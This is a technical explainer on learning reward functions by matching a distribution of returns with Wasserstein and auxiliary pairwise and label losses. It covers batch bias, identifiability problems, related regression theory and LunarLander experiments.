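All this fits the finding that lowering λ during training helped, though Haug and colleagues don't explain it this way. It might also explain why starting with a higher λ does no lasting harm. Early on, the network's ranking is close to random, so stretching it to fit the profile is of little use. A large λ keeps the returns close together while the network begins to learn an order from the expert's labels, and a smaller λ then spreads them out. This explanation is a guess that the experiments didn't test.

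### Small batches have a similar effect

A minibatch contains only some of the suffixes, so a suffix's rank within the batch only approximates its overall rank. In a batch of one, the rank carries no information. The only possible plan spreads the suffix over the whole profile, and its target is a random draw from it. The loss for a single suffix is the absolute error, so training pulls every return towards the profile's median, which is 2 in the five-state example.

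Larger batches weaken the pull. Suppose the profile spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 100. In a batch of b suffixes, the exact plan divides the profile into b equal slices, and the suffix with rank k draws its target from slice k. Averaged over many batches, a suffix that ranks above a share u of all suffixes has a target of

50 + (1 − 1/b)(100u − 50).

Under squared error, the learned returns would then run from about 5 to 95 with batches of 10, and from 0.5 to 99.5 with batches of 100. Haug and colleagues don't state their batch size, but unless their batches were very small, the entropy term was probably the bigger problem.

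In *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein* (2019), Fatras, Zine and colleagues studied the same effect in general. They computed the average plan over all batches for two sets of 20 numbers, and found that smaller batches blur it much as entropy does, although less at the extremes. They also used transport plans to give one photograph the colours of another, each with over 900,000 pixels. Batches that were too small narrowed the range of colours, which is the same kind of bunching, but batches of 1,000 were enough to keep a good range.

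*Expected Batch Optimal Transport Plans and Consequences for Flow Matching* (Boïté, Delon and Nadjahi, 2026) shows that batches of one always give the completely mixed plan. It also shows that when one distribution is a bell curve and the other has finitely many values, the extra transport cost shrinks in proportion to 1/k as the batch size k grows.

Bellemare and colleagues had already shown that sampling can make training converge to the wrong answer. Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model is trained to estimate this share by minimising the Wasserstein distance to one toss at a time. If the model's share of heads is θ, the distance is 1 − θ after heads and θ after tails. The average is 0.6(1 − θ) + 0.4θ = 0.6 − 0.2θ, which is smallest when θ = 1, so the model converges to predicting heads every time. This example samples the target, whereas Haug and colleagues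 use the whole target and sample the predictions, but both kinds of sampling favour distributions that are too narrow.

### Ways to reduce the batch bias

Bellemare and colleagues recommend replacing the Wasserstein distance with the Cramér distance,

∫ (F_P(x) − F_Q(x))² dx,

where F(x) is the share of the distribution at or below x. Without the square, and with absolute values instead, the same integral gives W₁. For the five-state example, the Cramér distance is 0.32. Like the Wasserstein distance, it takes into account how far apart values are, but its gradients are correct on average even when they come from samples of the target. When they trained a network to predict the year a song was written, the Cramér distance gave lower errors than the sampled Wasserstein loss.

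Switching to the Cramér distance would not by itself fully solve the problem here, because the samples come from the predictions. A batch of b predicted returns overestimates the Cramér distance by (1/b) ∫ F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx on average, where F is the cumulative distribution of all the predicted returns. This extra term is larger when the returns are more spread out, so minimising it would again pull them together. An equivalent formula based on the average distance between pairs of returns avoids this bias if no suffix is paired with itself. Haug and colleagues don't report trying the Cramér distance.

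Another approach is to keep the Wasserstein distance and correct for the error that minibatches introduce. The minibatch loss stays above zero even when the two distributions are identical, because two random batches from the same distribution differ. Fatras and colleagues introduced a corrected loss in 2021.

Most of the recent work comes from flow matching, a technique for training image generators that uses transport plans to pair random noise with training images. *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings* warns that longer training can't compensate for the bias of small batches, and uses much larger batches. *Scaling Online Optimal Transport Minibatches for Flow Matching* (2026) describes alternatives that compute the pairs for millions of samples before training starts or align the noise with the entire dataset. *Unbalanced W-Flow* (2026) discusses plans that don't have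 to match all the weight, so that a batch with an unusual mix of samples doesn't force bad pairings. Such plans would be risky for profile matching because they might leave the rare very high or very low returns unmatched.

These techniques are for images, where computing a plan for the whole dataset takes much more computation than it does for returns. Haug and colleagues' network had a single hidden layer of 16 units. A computer can run a network that small on a set of 20,000 states, calculate every suffix's return, and sort the returns in a fraction of a second. Each suffix's target would then depend on its rank among all the suffixes, even if each update used only a small batch. For a dataset too large to sort repeatedly, the algorithm could maintain running estimates of the quantiles, as Subasic and colleagues do for their judges' scores.

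## Why many different rewards match the same distribution

A reward function can match the target distribution of returns perfectly and still rank behaviours incorrectly. Haug and colleagues explain this with a symmetry argument. Some rearrangements of the states change the reward function but leave the distribution of returns, and therefore the Wasserstein loss, unchanged.

### Rearranging the states

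The argument is simplest with a discount factor of 0, where the histogram contains single-step rewards. In the five-state example, the demonstrators visit each state once, and the true rewards are 0 for A and D, 1 for B, 4 for C and 2 for E. A candidate reward function that swaps the rewards of C and D has zero loss, because the histogram still contains two 0s, a 1, a 2 and a 4. But it gives the highest reward to D, whose true reward is 0, and no reward to C, the best state.

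In general, let ρ be the distribution of visited states and let σ be a map that sends each state to a state. The map preserves ρ if σ∗ρ = ρ, which means that the states landing in any set S account for the same share of visits as S itself. Now replace the reward function R with R∘σ, which gives each state the reward of the state that σ sends it to. Then

(R∘σ)∗ρ = R∗(σ∗ρ) = R∗ρ.

The loss depends on the reward function only through this histogram, so it doesn't change.

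In a continuous space there are usually infinitely many such maps. *Unlinked Monotone Regression* (Balabdaoui, Doss and Durot, 2020) gives a simple example. Let x be a position between 0 and 1, with all positions equally common. The functions x and 1 − 2|x − ½| both have values spread evenly from 0 to 1. As rewards for a robot on a track, the first would send it to the right-hand end and the second to the middle.

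### 120 rewards for five suffixes

With γ above 0, we rearrange the returns of suffixes instead of the rewards of states. The new returns also have to come from some reward function, but in the five-state example they always do. Rearranging the earlier rule for working out returns backwards gives

R(s_t) = G_t − γG_(t+1),

where G is 0 after the last step. No state appears twice, so we can choose the five returns freely and solve for the five rewards. There are 5! = 120 ways to assign the profile's five values to the five suffixes, and each of them gives a reward function with zero loss. This is one of them:

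| Suffix | True return | Assigned return | True reward of first state | Reward that produces the assigned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| BC | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ABC | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DE | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The true returns of the two demonstrations are 1.5 and 1, but this reward function gives them 3 and 4, so it ranks the second above the first. Half of the 120 reward functions do the same, because exchanging the values of ABC and DE turns every correct ranking into a wrong one.

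Averaged over all 120 matches, a suffix's return is wrong by 1.2. Giving every suffix the profile's median of 2 would fit the profile badly, but the average error would be only 0.9. The number of matches also grows quickly with the number of suffixes. Ten suffixes with different returns and no repeated states would have 3.6 million matches.

### Turning the scale upside down

Haug and colleagues mention another symmetry, which acts on the values instead of the states. If a function of the returns leaves the profile unchanged, applying it to a matching candidate's returns gives another match.

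This can reverse the task. In the earlier grid world, the goal has a reward of +10, the failure state has −10 and all other states have 0. Suppose half the demonstrations reach the goal and half reach the failure state, by routes of the same length. The profile is then symmetric about zero, so reversing the sign of every reward gives the same profile. A policy trained on the reversed rewards would take the shortest route to the failure state.

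### What repeated states and small networks rule out

Fewer rewards match the profile when the demonstrations pass through the same states, or when they succeed and fail in unequal numbers. Suppose a hundred novices in the corridor all walk straight to one end, seventy to the pit and thirty to the exit. The returns along the exit route are 6.2, 8 and 10, and each has 10% of the profile's weight. The returns along the pit route are −18.1, −19 and −20, and each has 23.3%.

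Because the weights differ, a matching reward function has to give the three high values to the exit route and the three low ones to the pit route. That leaves 36 assignments. Both routes also start in the middle cell, so the formula for R(s_t) has to produce the same reward for that cell on each route. Only 4 of the 36 assignments meet this condition, and all 4 correctly rank reaching the exit above falling into the pit.

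Two of the four still lead to the wrong policy. They give the exit a reward of 6.2 and the cell before it 4.42, instead of 10 and −1. From the middle cell onwards, the returns along the exit route become 8, 10 and 6.2 instead of 6.2, 8 and 10, so the histogram is the same. But a walker can collect 4.42 repeatedly by pacing between the middle cell and the cell next to the exit. Pacing forever then has a return of 15.7 and walking to the exit has a return of 8, compared with −10 and 6.2 under the true rewards.

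A small network rules out more of the possibilities. Haug and colleagues used one with 8 inputs and about 160 adjustable weights, so it can't produce most rearrangements of 20,000 states. But they point out that a sufficiently flexible network will still have many very different settings with nearly the same loss.

Even when the reward is a weighted sum of features, different weights can give the same distribution. For example, suppose a robot's speed and tilt are independent measurements that follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Then speed, minus speed, tilt, and 0.6 × speed + 0.8 × tilt all have the same distribution. *Deconvolution in unlinked linear models* (Balabdaoui, Di Noia and Durot, 2025) studies data where each output is a weighted sum of input features plus noise, but it is unknown which output belongs to which input. Under certain conditions, the error in the paper's estimate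 of the distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of data points, even if several sets of weights give that distribution. A close fit to the distribution is therefore not evidence that the weights are right.

### If the order is right, matching is enough

Rigollet and Weed (2018), in *Uncoupled isotonic regression via minimum Wasserstein deconvolution*, prove a result about functions that put their inputs in the same order. If f and g both rank the inputs x₁, …, xₙ from lowest to highest in the same way, then

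( (1/n) Σ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|^p )^(1/p) = W_p(values of f, values of g).

The left side is an ordinary error, which compares the functions input by input. The right side compares only their histograms.

The proof uses the transport plan that moves the weight at f(xᵢ) to g(xᵢ) for every input. The cost of this plan gives the left side. Because f and g order the inputs alike, no two of these moves cross. In one dimension, a plan without crossings has the lowest cost, so the cost of this plan also gives the right side.

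For profile matching, the inputs are suffixes, f is the true return and g is the candidate's return. Suppose the true returns of C, BC, E, ABC and DE are 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1, and a candidate gives them returns of 5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1. The candidate ranks the suffixes in the right order, so the average error and W₁ are both 0.4. In that case, training on the Wasserstein loss is like ordinary regression with a correct return for every suffix.

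If the order is wrong, the plan in the proof is still possible but may no longer be optimal. The Wasserstein distance is therefore never larger than the true error, but it can be much smaller. For the reward function in the table above, W₁ is 0 but the average error is 1.8. So a large loss always means that the returns are wrong, but a small loss means that they are nearly right only if the order is also right.

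Bao, Eshraghi and Wang (2026) remark in *Brenier Isotonic Regression* that the connection between transport and regression is easy to miss, because transport compares two unpaired sets and regression needs pairs. An order shared by the two sets determines which elements to pair.

If an expert could rank every suffix, that ranking and a profile would therefore determine all the returns, and so the reward of every visited state. But fully ranking 20,000 suffixes takes about 257,000 pairwise comparisons, even with an efficient method. In practice, the expert can provide only a small part of the order, by ordering some pairs of suffixes or labelling some suffixes with their returns.

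### Noise in the expert's scores

So far the profile has consisted of true returns. A human expert's scores would contain errors, which would make the profile too wide. Suppose the true returns have a standard deviation of 2 and the expert's errors are independent of them, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2.5. A network that ordered the returns correctly and matched this profile would stretch them by about a quarter, and collecting more scores wouldn't fix this.

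*Learning relationships between data obtained independently* (Carpentier and Schlüter, 2016) studies a version of this problem in which one agency records wages, another records house prices, and the goal is to learn how spending on housing depends on income. If people with higher incomes spend more and there is no noise, matching percentiles recovers this relationship, just as sorting does for returns. If there is noise, the method first estimates the noise-free distribution, a step called deconvolution.

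They tested this on 733 London wards, relating house prices to the share of residents with a degree after discarding the record of which price went with which share. Matching percentiles gave a mean squared error of 8.62, and deconvolution lowered it to 8.23 at best. They had to guess the noise distribution, but found that any reasonable guess helped.

Their explicit error bound assumes that the relationship is smooth. Rigollet and Weed dropped this assumption and worked out how quickly the error can shrink as the number of data points n grows. With noise that follows a bell curve, the best possible rate is log log n / log n. With paired data it is n^(−1/3), which is far better:

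| Data points | Paired data | Unpaired data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.15 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. A million times as much unpaired data reduces the error by only about half.

The method also requires knowing the distribution of the noise. Otherwise, as Rigollet and Weed point out, the function could be constant and all the variation could be noise. For a profile, every suffix could then be equally good, and the expert's scores could differ only by mistake.

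Other kinds of noise are easier to handle. Balabdaoui and colleagues (2020) proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) if the noise takes only a few possible values, such as one point too high or too low. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, they proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/10).

An expert could probably score one batch of recordings and use the profile to train the network on a different batch from the same demonstrators. *Minimax Optimal rates of convergence in the shuffled regression, unlinked regression* (Durot and Mukherjee, 2024) compares scores for the same items, with the labels lost, to scores for different items from the same source. Scores for the same items allow a faster rate of convergence only if the noise is below roughly n^(−1/2), or about 0.007 for 20,000 suffixes. Human scores are surely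 noisier than that on any ordinary scale.

All these rates for unpaired scores assume that the order is known, which makes them optimistic for profile matching.

### Which differences matter for the policy

A reward function that doesn't match the profile may still be good enough, because ambiguity is harmful only if it changes the result in the intended application. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same test as Skalse and colleagues and assumes a learning algorithm could end up with any reward function that fits.

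A profile is not sufficient for finding the best policy, as the corridor with a hundred novices shows. The loss is also a poor guide to which errors are serious:

| Reward function | W₁ from the profile | Best policy from the middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | Walk to the exit |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.67 | Walk to the exit |
| All rewards doubled | 15.7 | Walk to the exit |
| Pit changed from −20 to +5 | 15.8 | Walk to the exit |
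| Exit 6.2, cell before it 4.42 | 0 | Pace forever |

Potential-based shaping, the safe change described earlier, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The version in the table gives a potential of 2 to the cells on either side of the middle and 0 to the rest. This raises the middle cell's reward from −1 to 0.8 and lowers its neighbours' rewards from −1 to −3. Suffixes that start in either neighbour lose 2 from their returns and the others stay the same, so the profile changes even though the best policy does not.

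Skalse and colleagues note that fewer kinds of shaping are possible when rewards depend only on the current state, because the added term usually depends on the next state too. This shaping works because both of the middle cell's neighbours have the same potential. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward is also safe. It can be harmful in the corridor, where attempts can end. Adding 3 to every reward would give pacing forever a return of 20 and walking to the exit only 14.3.

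Whether a change is harmless also depends on what the reward function is for. Suppose someone uses the shaped rewards to grade partial attempts. A walker that reaches the exit from the cell next to it gets 6, while one that reaches it from the middle gets 6.2. Their true returns are 8 and 6.2, so the grades rank them in the wrong order. The mismatch with the profile is a useful warning for this purpose.

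Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't. A profile and a ranking of the suffixes meet this condition, because doubling every reward changes only the profile and exchanging the returns of two suffixes changes only the ranking.

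## The extra labels that choose among matching rewards

A profile describes the demonstrations as a group without identifying which of them are good, so Haug and colleagues ask the expert for two more kinds of label. The expert says which trajectory has the higher return in some pairs, and gives the return as a number for a few single trajectories. Each kind of label adds a term to the training loss.

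### Ordered pairs

Let g(s) be the return that the network assigns to s, which can be a whole trajectory or a suffix. If the expert ranks s′ above s, the loss for that pair is

−log( exp(g(s′)) / (exp(g(s)) + exp(g(s′))) ),

and the pair loss is the sum over all labelled pairs. The fraction comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, where it is the probability that a judge prefers s′ to s. It depends only on the gap g(s′) − g(s):

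| Gap | Probability of the expert's answer | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

In the five-state example, the demonstration ABC has a true return of 1.5 and DE has 1. The candidate from the section on training gives them 0.5 and 1, a gap of −0.5. If the expert labels this pair, training pushes the return of ABC up and that of DE down, each with a strength of 0.62.

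The pair loss depends only on the gaps between returns, so adding 100 to every return leaves it unchanged. It also keeps falling as correct gaps grow, so a network trained on pairs alone could keep spreading its returns apart throughout training. Even at the true returns, where the gap between ABC and DE is 0.5, the pair loss pushes them further apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.38. It therefore conflicts slightly with the Wasserstein loss at that point.

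The loss also depends on the scale of the returns. If returns are in the hundreds, nearly every correctly ordered pair has a loss close to zero, while a wrongly ordered pair can have a loss in the hundreds. Haug and colleagues normalised the targets during training, which presumably kept the gaps between returns moderate.

The formula treats every annotator as equally reliable. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, multiply the gap by a reliability score for each annotator, which they estimate from the comparisons. With a gap of 0.5, an annotator with a score of 1 has a 62% chance of answering correctly, and one with a score of 2 has a 73% chance. They prove that this extracts more information from the same comparisons when annotators differ in reliability. The same correction could be used on pairs that a team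 of surgeons labels for a reward network.

### Labelled returns

For trajectories s₁, …, sₙ with labelled returns y₁, …, yₙ, the loss is

√( (g(s₁) − y₁)² + … + (g(sₙ) − yₙ)² ).

If the expert labels C with 4 and DE with 1, the candidate's returns of 2 and 1 give a loss of 2.

As in the Wasserstein loss with p = 2, the square root keeps the gradient from shrinking as the errors shrink. If this gradient outweighs those of the other losses, and the network is flexible enough, the best fit matches the labels exactly. With a plain squared error, any competing loss would move the predictions slightly away from the labels. An exact match is useful when the labels come from a simulator, but less so when they are a surgeon's rough estimates.

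### The combined objective

The full training loss is a weighted sum:

L = c₁ × (Wasserstein loss) + c₂ × (pair loss) + c₃ × (label loss).

Whoever trains the network chooses the three constants, and Haug and colleagues don't report theirs. Each term leaves something open that another can settle:

| Term | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The values of the returns and their spacing | Which suffix has which return |
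| Ordered pairs | Which of two suffixes is better | The size of the gap and the zero point |
| Labelled returns | The position of a few suffixes on the scale | All the other suffixes |

For example, in the grid world with a symmetric profile, reversing the sign of every reward gave another perfect match. One labelled return from an attempt that reached the goal is enough to rule out the reversed version, and so is one pair with a success and a failure.

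### Counting the rewards that remain

The five-state example had 120 reward functions that matched the profile perfectly. Extra labels reduce the number as follows:

| Extra labels | Matching reward functions left |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| C above E | 60 |
| C above E, and BC above ABC | 30 |
| C above BC, and BC above E | 20 |
| C has a return of 4 | 24 |
| C has a return of 4, and DE has a return of 1 | 6 |
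| The full order | 1 |

One pair always removes half of the 120, and a second pair on two other suffixes removes half of the rest. If the pairs share a suffix, the second can remove more or less than half. Four pairs are enough to give the full order here (C above BC, BC above E, E above ABC, and ABC above DE), but choosing those four requires already knowing the order. Otherwise, sorting five items can take seven comparisons.

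There are n! possible orders for n items. Each comparison has two possible answers, so sorting the items takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. One of Haug and colleagues' sets of demonstrations had 21,000 time steps, and therefore 21,000 suffixes, for which this minimum is about 271,000 comparisons.

They typically used 10 to 50 randomly chosen pairs and fewer than 10 labelled returns, which they picked by hand from trajectories near the lowest or highest return. A labelled return can rule out more orders than a pair. If all the suffixes have different returns and the profile is exact, one label rules out all but one in 21,000 of the possible orders, about as many as 14 perfectly chosen pairs would. It rules out fewer with a profile of 20 to 50 bins. Even on the generous assumption of an exact profile, 50 pairs and 9 labelled returns supply only about 180 of the 271,000 answers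 needed to determine the order.

### Why so few labels might be enough

Haug and colleagues don't explain where the rest of the information comes from. It most likely comes from the network itself, which has only 161 adjustable weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the network can represent at most 2^5,152 reward functions, and so at most that many orders. This limit makes about 98% of the 271,000 answers unnecessary before the expert labels anything.

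The remaining 5,152 is far more than 180, but it is an upper limit that includes many erratic functions, and networks this small usually learn smooth ones. Two consecutive moments of a landing have almost the same position and speed, so the network gives them almost the same reward, and a label on one suffix also affects the network's estimates for neighbouring suffixes.

If the reward function is even simpler, a weighted sum of eight features, then a suffix's return is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. Each suffix is then a point in eight dimensions, and the reward function ranks the points along some direction. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies rankings of points by their distance from a reference point, which include rankings along a direction. For n points in d dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows like n^(2d)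 instead of n!. For 21,000 suffixes and eight dimensions, about 200 well-chosen comparisons could in principle identify the ranking.

Randomly chosen pairs are much less efficient. Jamieson and Nowak prove that identifying the exact ranking from random pairs requires nearly all the possible pairs. With eight dimensions, even 90% of the 220 million pairs would give less than a 50% chance of finding it. But a useful reward function doesn't need the exact ranking. As a rough estimate, 50 random pairs with eight features would leave about a tenth of all pairs in the wrong order.

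The profile also narrows down the possible reward functions more when the reward function is simple. In *Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression*, Balabdaoui, Slawski and Steffani (2025) study when the distribution of a weighted sum determines its weights. If the features are independent and share the same distribution, which has finite moments and is not normal, the weights are determined except for their order and signs. That leaves at most 8 possibilities for two features, 48 for three and about 10 million for eight. Even with eight features, 24 comparisons that each halved the possibilities would be enough to choose among them.

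Real features rarely meet these conditions. For example, a lander's height and speed are not independent. Balabdaoui and colleagues also show that one feature can have the same distribution as the sum of two others. A reward for that feature then gives the same profile as a reward for the other two.

Bell-curve features are the hardest case. In the earlier example of a robot's speed and tilt, any two weights whose squares add up to 1 produce the same profile, so the possible weights form a circle. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for tilt, and the expert gives a reward of 2.2 to a state with speed 1 and tilt 2. Only two points on the circle match this label, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.28, 0.96). One ordered pair of states can then identify the true weights. For example, the true weights rank a state with speed 1 and no tilt above a state with tilt 0.5 and no speed, while the other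 weights rank them the opposite way.

Balabdaoui and Chen (2026), in *Semi-supervised learning in unmatched linear regression using an empirical likelihood approach*, analyse this combination in general, using a large set of unlinked inputs and outputs plus a small set of linked pairs, which correspond to labelled returns. The linked pairs remove any ambiguity that the unlinked data leave. The method needs no hand-tuned constants, because it maximises the likelihood of all the data together, which weights the two sets by their sizes. However, it requires knowing the distribution of the noise, and the theory assumes that the linked set grows in proportion to the unlinked one. Having fewer than 10 labels alongside 21,000 suffixes is far from meeting that assumption.

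### The same problem in ordinary regression

In *Uncoupled Regression from Pairwise Comparison Data*, Xu, Honda and colleagues (2019) study a problem that starts from almost the same information as profile matching: inputs without labels, the distribution of the target values, and comparisons showing which of two inputs has the higher target. One of their examples is predicting salaries, where people may refuse to reveal what they earn but be willing to say which of two people earns more.

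They want a function h whose predictions have the smallest average squared error. Expanding the error gives

average of (h(X) − Y)² = average of h(X)² − 2 × average of Y·h(X) + average of Y².

The unlabelled inputs supply the average of h(X)², and the target distribution supplies the average of Y². Only the middle term requires knowing which target belongs to which input, and the comparisons help to estimate it. A person's chance of winning a salary comparison with a randomly chosen person equals their salary percentile, so someone at the 90th percentile wins 90% of the time. The winners are therefore a sample weighted by percentile, and the average of h over the winners equals twice the average of percentile × h(X).

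If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the percentile is the target, so half the winners' average gives exactly the missing number. Xu and colleagues propose two methods for other distributions:

- *Risk approximation* replaces each target with a straight-line function of its percentile, choosing the line that fits the target distribution best. This works poorly if the distribution is far from even, as it would be for a profile with all its weight on 0 and 1.
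- *Target transformation* learns to predict percentiles, which are always evenly spread, and then converts them back to target values. This can go wrong when the targets are noisy. Suppose a person is equally likely to earn £30,000, at the 50th percentile, or £90,000, at the 90th. The average percentile is 70. If the 70th percentile is £45,000, the method predicts that, although the average salary is £60,000.

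Xu and colleagues prove that risk approximation converges to the best available function when the targets are evenly spread. The excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in both the number of inputs and the number of comparisons, which is the best possible rate without further assumptions. For other distributions, both methods can leave an error that more data won't remove.

They also prove that no method can always avoid this. Their counterexample has two groups of inputs of equal size, with scores that are low (0 to 1), middling (1 to 2) or high (3 to 4). It compares two possible worlds:

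| | Low | Middling | High | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, both groups | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.83 |
| World 2, left group | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| World 2, right group | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1.92 |

In both worlds, a third of all scores fall in each range, and an input from the left group beats one from the right exactly half the time. The distribution and any number of comparisons therefore look the same, but the right group is better on average only in World 2.

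The counterexample depends on inputs that look alike getting different scores. This can't happen when a simulator computes the return from the states, so a complete ranking and the profile are then enough. It could happen with a human expert, who might well give different scores to two similar operations. Labelled returns would eventually reveal which world is the real one, but determining whether a third or a half of the left group's scores are middling takes several dozen labels in that group alone.

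### What the regression experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on nine standard datasets, fitting linear functions with 5,000 comparisons and repeating each experiment 100 times. They compared them with ordinary regression on fully labelled data, and with a simpler method that learns a ranking from the comparisons and gives each input the target value at the same quantile. These are the mean squared errors for three of the datasets:

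| Dataset | Full labels | Risk approximation | Target transformation | Ranking, then quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 24.5 | 29.5 | 22.5 | 110.3 |
| Concrete | 109.5 | 111.7 | 139.1 | 322.9 |
| Power plant | 20.6 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 372.2 |

On housing, target transformation did slightly better than full labels, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. With few comparisons, target transformation was unstable and risk approximation was safer.

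The power plant result supports the idea that a simple function can make up for missing comparisons. The dataset has 7,654 examples, and sorting that many would take at least 88,000 comparisons in the worst case. But the function used only four features, and 5,000 random comparisons gave nearly the same accuracy as labelling every example.

Quantile matching did badly on all nine datasets, with errors 2.7 to 18 times those of full labels. This seems to count against profile matching, which chooses its targets in much the same way. Xu and colleagues point out that noise in the targets makes quantile matching unreliable, but noise probably doesn't explain all of the error. If the targets and the best predictions follow bell curves with a correlation of r, quantile matching with the inputs in the right order multiplies the error by 2/(1 + r), which is never more than 2. The ranking method they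 used must therefore have put many inputs in the wrong order as well, and a better ranking would have made the comparison closer.

Some methods combine an order with a scale but change the scores less than quantile matching does. Xie and colleagues take the order from human comparisons and the scale from a predictive model's scores, then change the scores as little as possible to fit the order. For example, if humans rank four items from worst to best and the model scores them 1, 3, 2 and 4 in that order, the method averages the two scores that conflict, giving 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. Quantile matching would give 1, 2, 3 and 4. In their experiments, the adjusted scores were consistently more accurate than either the human judgements or the model's scores alone.

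### Larger networks

If a small network supplies most of the missing information, a larger one may need many more labels. On the earlier count, the number of weights stops ruling out orders at about 8,500 weights of 32 bits each, since 8,500 × 32 is roughly 271,000. Modern networks are far larger. Training often favours smooth functions, so these networks don't necessarily learn erratic ones, but the limit on what they can represent no longer rules out any orders.

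The order is also harder to learn when inputs have more features. Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, study a method that ranks a large set of inputs, labels a few of them with values, and fills in the rest from their labelled neighbours in the ranking. It then gives a new input the value of the most similar input in the set. They assume only that similar inputs have similar values. With eight features and no ranking, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many labels. With a perfect ranking, it takes about 32 times as many labels and 10,000 times as many ranked inputs. With 20 features and a perfect ranking, it still takes about 32 times as many labels, but 10 billion times as many ranked inputs.

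A profile could do much of what the labels do in that method, since it already gives the values and their spacing, but it can't reduce the number of inputs to rank. These are worst-case rates, and a network that picks out a few relevant features could do much better.

Bain, Rashidi and Chrastil (2026), in *Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks*, give an idea of how much labelled data a larger network needs in practice. They trained an image network to judge which of two faces is older. To estimate the age of a new face, they compared it with reference faces of known age and chose the age at which the network's answer was closest to 50–50. With 100 labelled faces, which make 4,950 pairs, the average error was 13.9 years. A network trained to predict ages directly from the same 100 faces had an average error of 22.6 years and predicted similar ages for nearly everyone.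 With 19,708 training faces, the pairwise method's error fell to 3.64 years.

Bain and colleagues built their pairs from known ages and didn't use a target distribution. A distribution of ages could set the scale in place of the reference faces, but the network would still have to learn to order faces by age. Even with thousands of pairs made from 100 faces, its estimates were off by 14 years on average.

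## What the LunarLander experiments measured

Haug and colleagues tested their method only on LunarLander, a small simulation in which a program steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulator computes the true rewards, so they could use it in place of an expert and then check what the network had learned.

### The task

The lander starts at the top of the screen with a random push. In each frame, the program fires the main engine or one of two side engines, or does nothing. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation for the current version lists the eight features that describe a state: two coordinates, two velocities, the angle, the speed of rotation, and whether each leg is touching the ground. An attempt ends when the lander crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest.

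The simulator's source code, Oleg Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, gives each state a score:

Φ = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × |angle| + 10 for each leg on the ground.

The reward for a frame is the change in Φ since the previous frame, minus 0.3 if the main engine fires or 0.03 if a side engine fires. In the last frame, the lander instead gets +100 for coming to rest or −100 for crashing or leaving the screen.

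Without discounting, the changes in Φ over a whole attempt add up to its final value minus its initial value. Φ is about −141 at the start (lower if the push is strong) and +20 on the pad, so the approach earns at least 161 points. With the landing bonus, and about 30 points deducted for fuel, a good landing earns about 230 or more. The task counts as solved at an average return of 200, which a lander can't normally reach without landing.

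### What the network can't represent

The reward network had eight inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and one output. Haug and colleagues chose eight inputs because they describe the true reward as a function of eight features, which isn't quite right. In the code, the reward depends on how the features changed since the last frame and on which engine fired, and a network that receives only the current state lacks that information.

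The landing bonus causes a similar problem. The simulator awards it when its physics engine marks the lander as at rest, but none of the eight features records that status. The network therefore has to give nearly the same reward to the frame that earns the bonus as to the still frames just before it.

So the network can't reproduce the true reward exactly, but it could still lead to the right policy. Apart from fuel and the last frame, the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which we can rewrite as

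[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, the safe change described earlier, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. With γ = 0.99, the remainder is a hundredth of the new state's score, and a network can compute a score from the current state. But a suffix that starts high above the pad has a high return under the true rewards, because the lander can still earn reward by approaching, and a low return under these simplified rewards, because the lander spends many frames far from the pad. A network that learned the simplified rewards would land well but match the profile badly.

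### Three extra demonstrations

Haug and colleagues got demonstrators of varied skill by training a policy on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and saving a copy after every round of training. The copies flew badly early in training and well by the end. They then recorded attempts by different copies and calculated the profile from the true return of every suffix.

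| Set | Demonstrations | Time steps |
|---|---|---|
| D100 | Attempts by 100 policies of low to medium skill | 20,000 |
| D101 | D100 plus three attempts by a near-optimal policy | 21,000 |
| D125 | D100 plus attempts by 25 good to optimal policies | 53,000 |

They fitted a reward function to each set and used PPO to train new policies on each fitted function. With D100, the lander learned to hover over the pad without landing. Some policies saved during this training had higher true returns than the best demonstration, but the learned reward function gave them mediocre scores, so training did not favor them.

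With D101, the lander touched down and switched its engines off. Its average return was above 200, slightly better than the best demonstration. The learned returns also correlated much better with the true ones.

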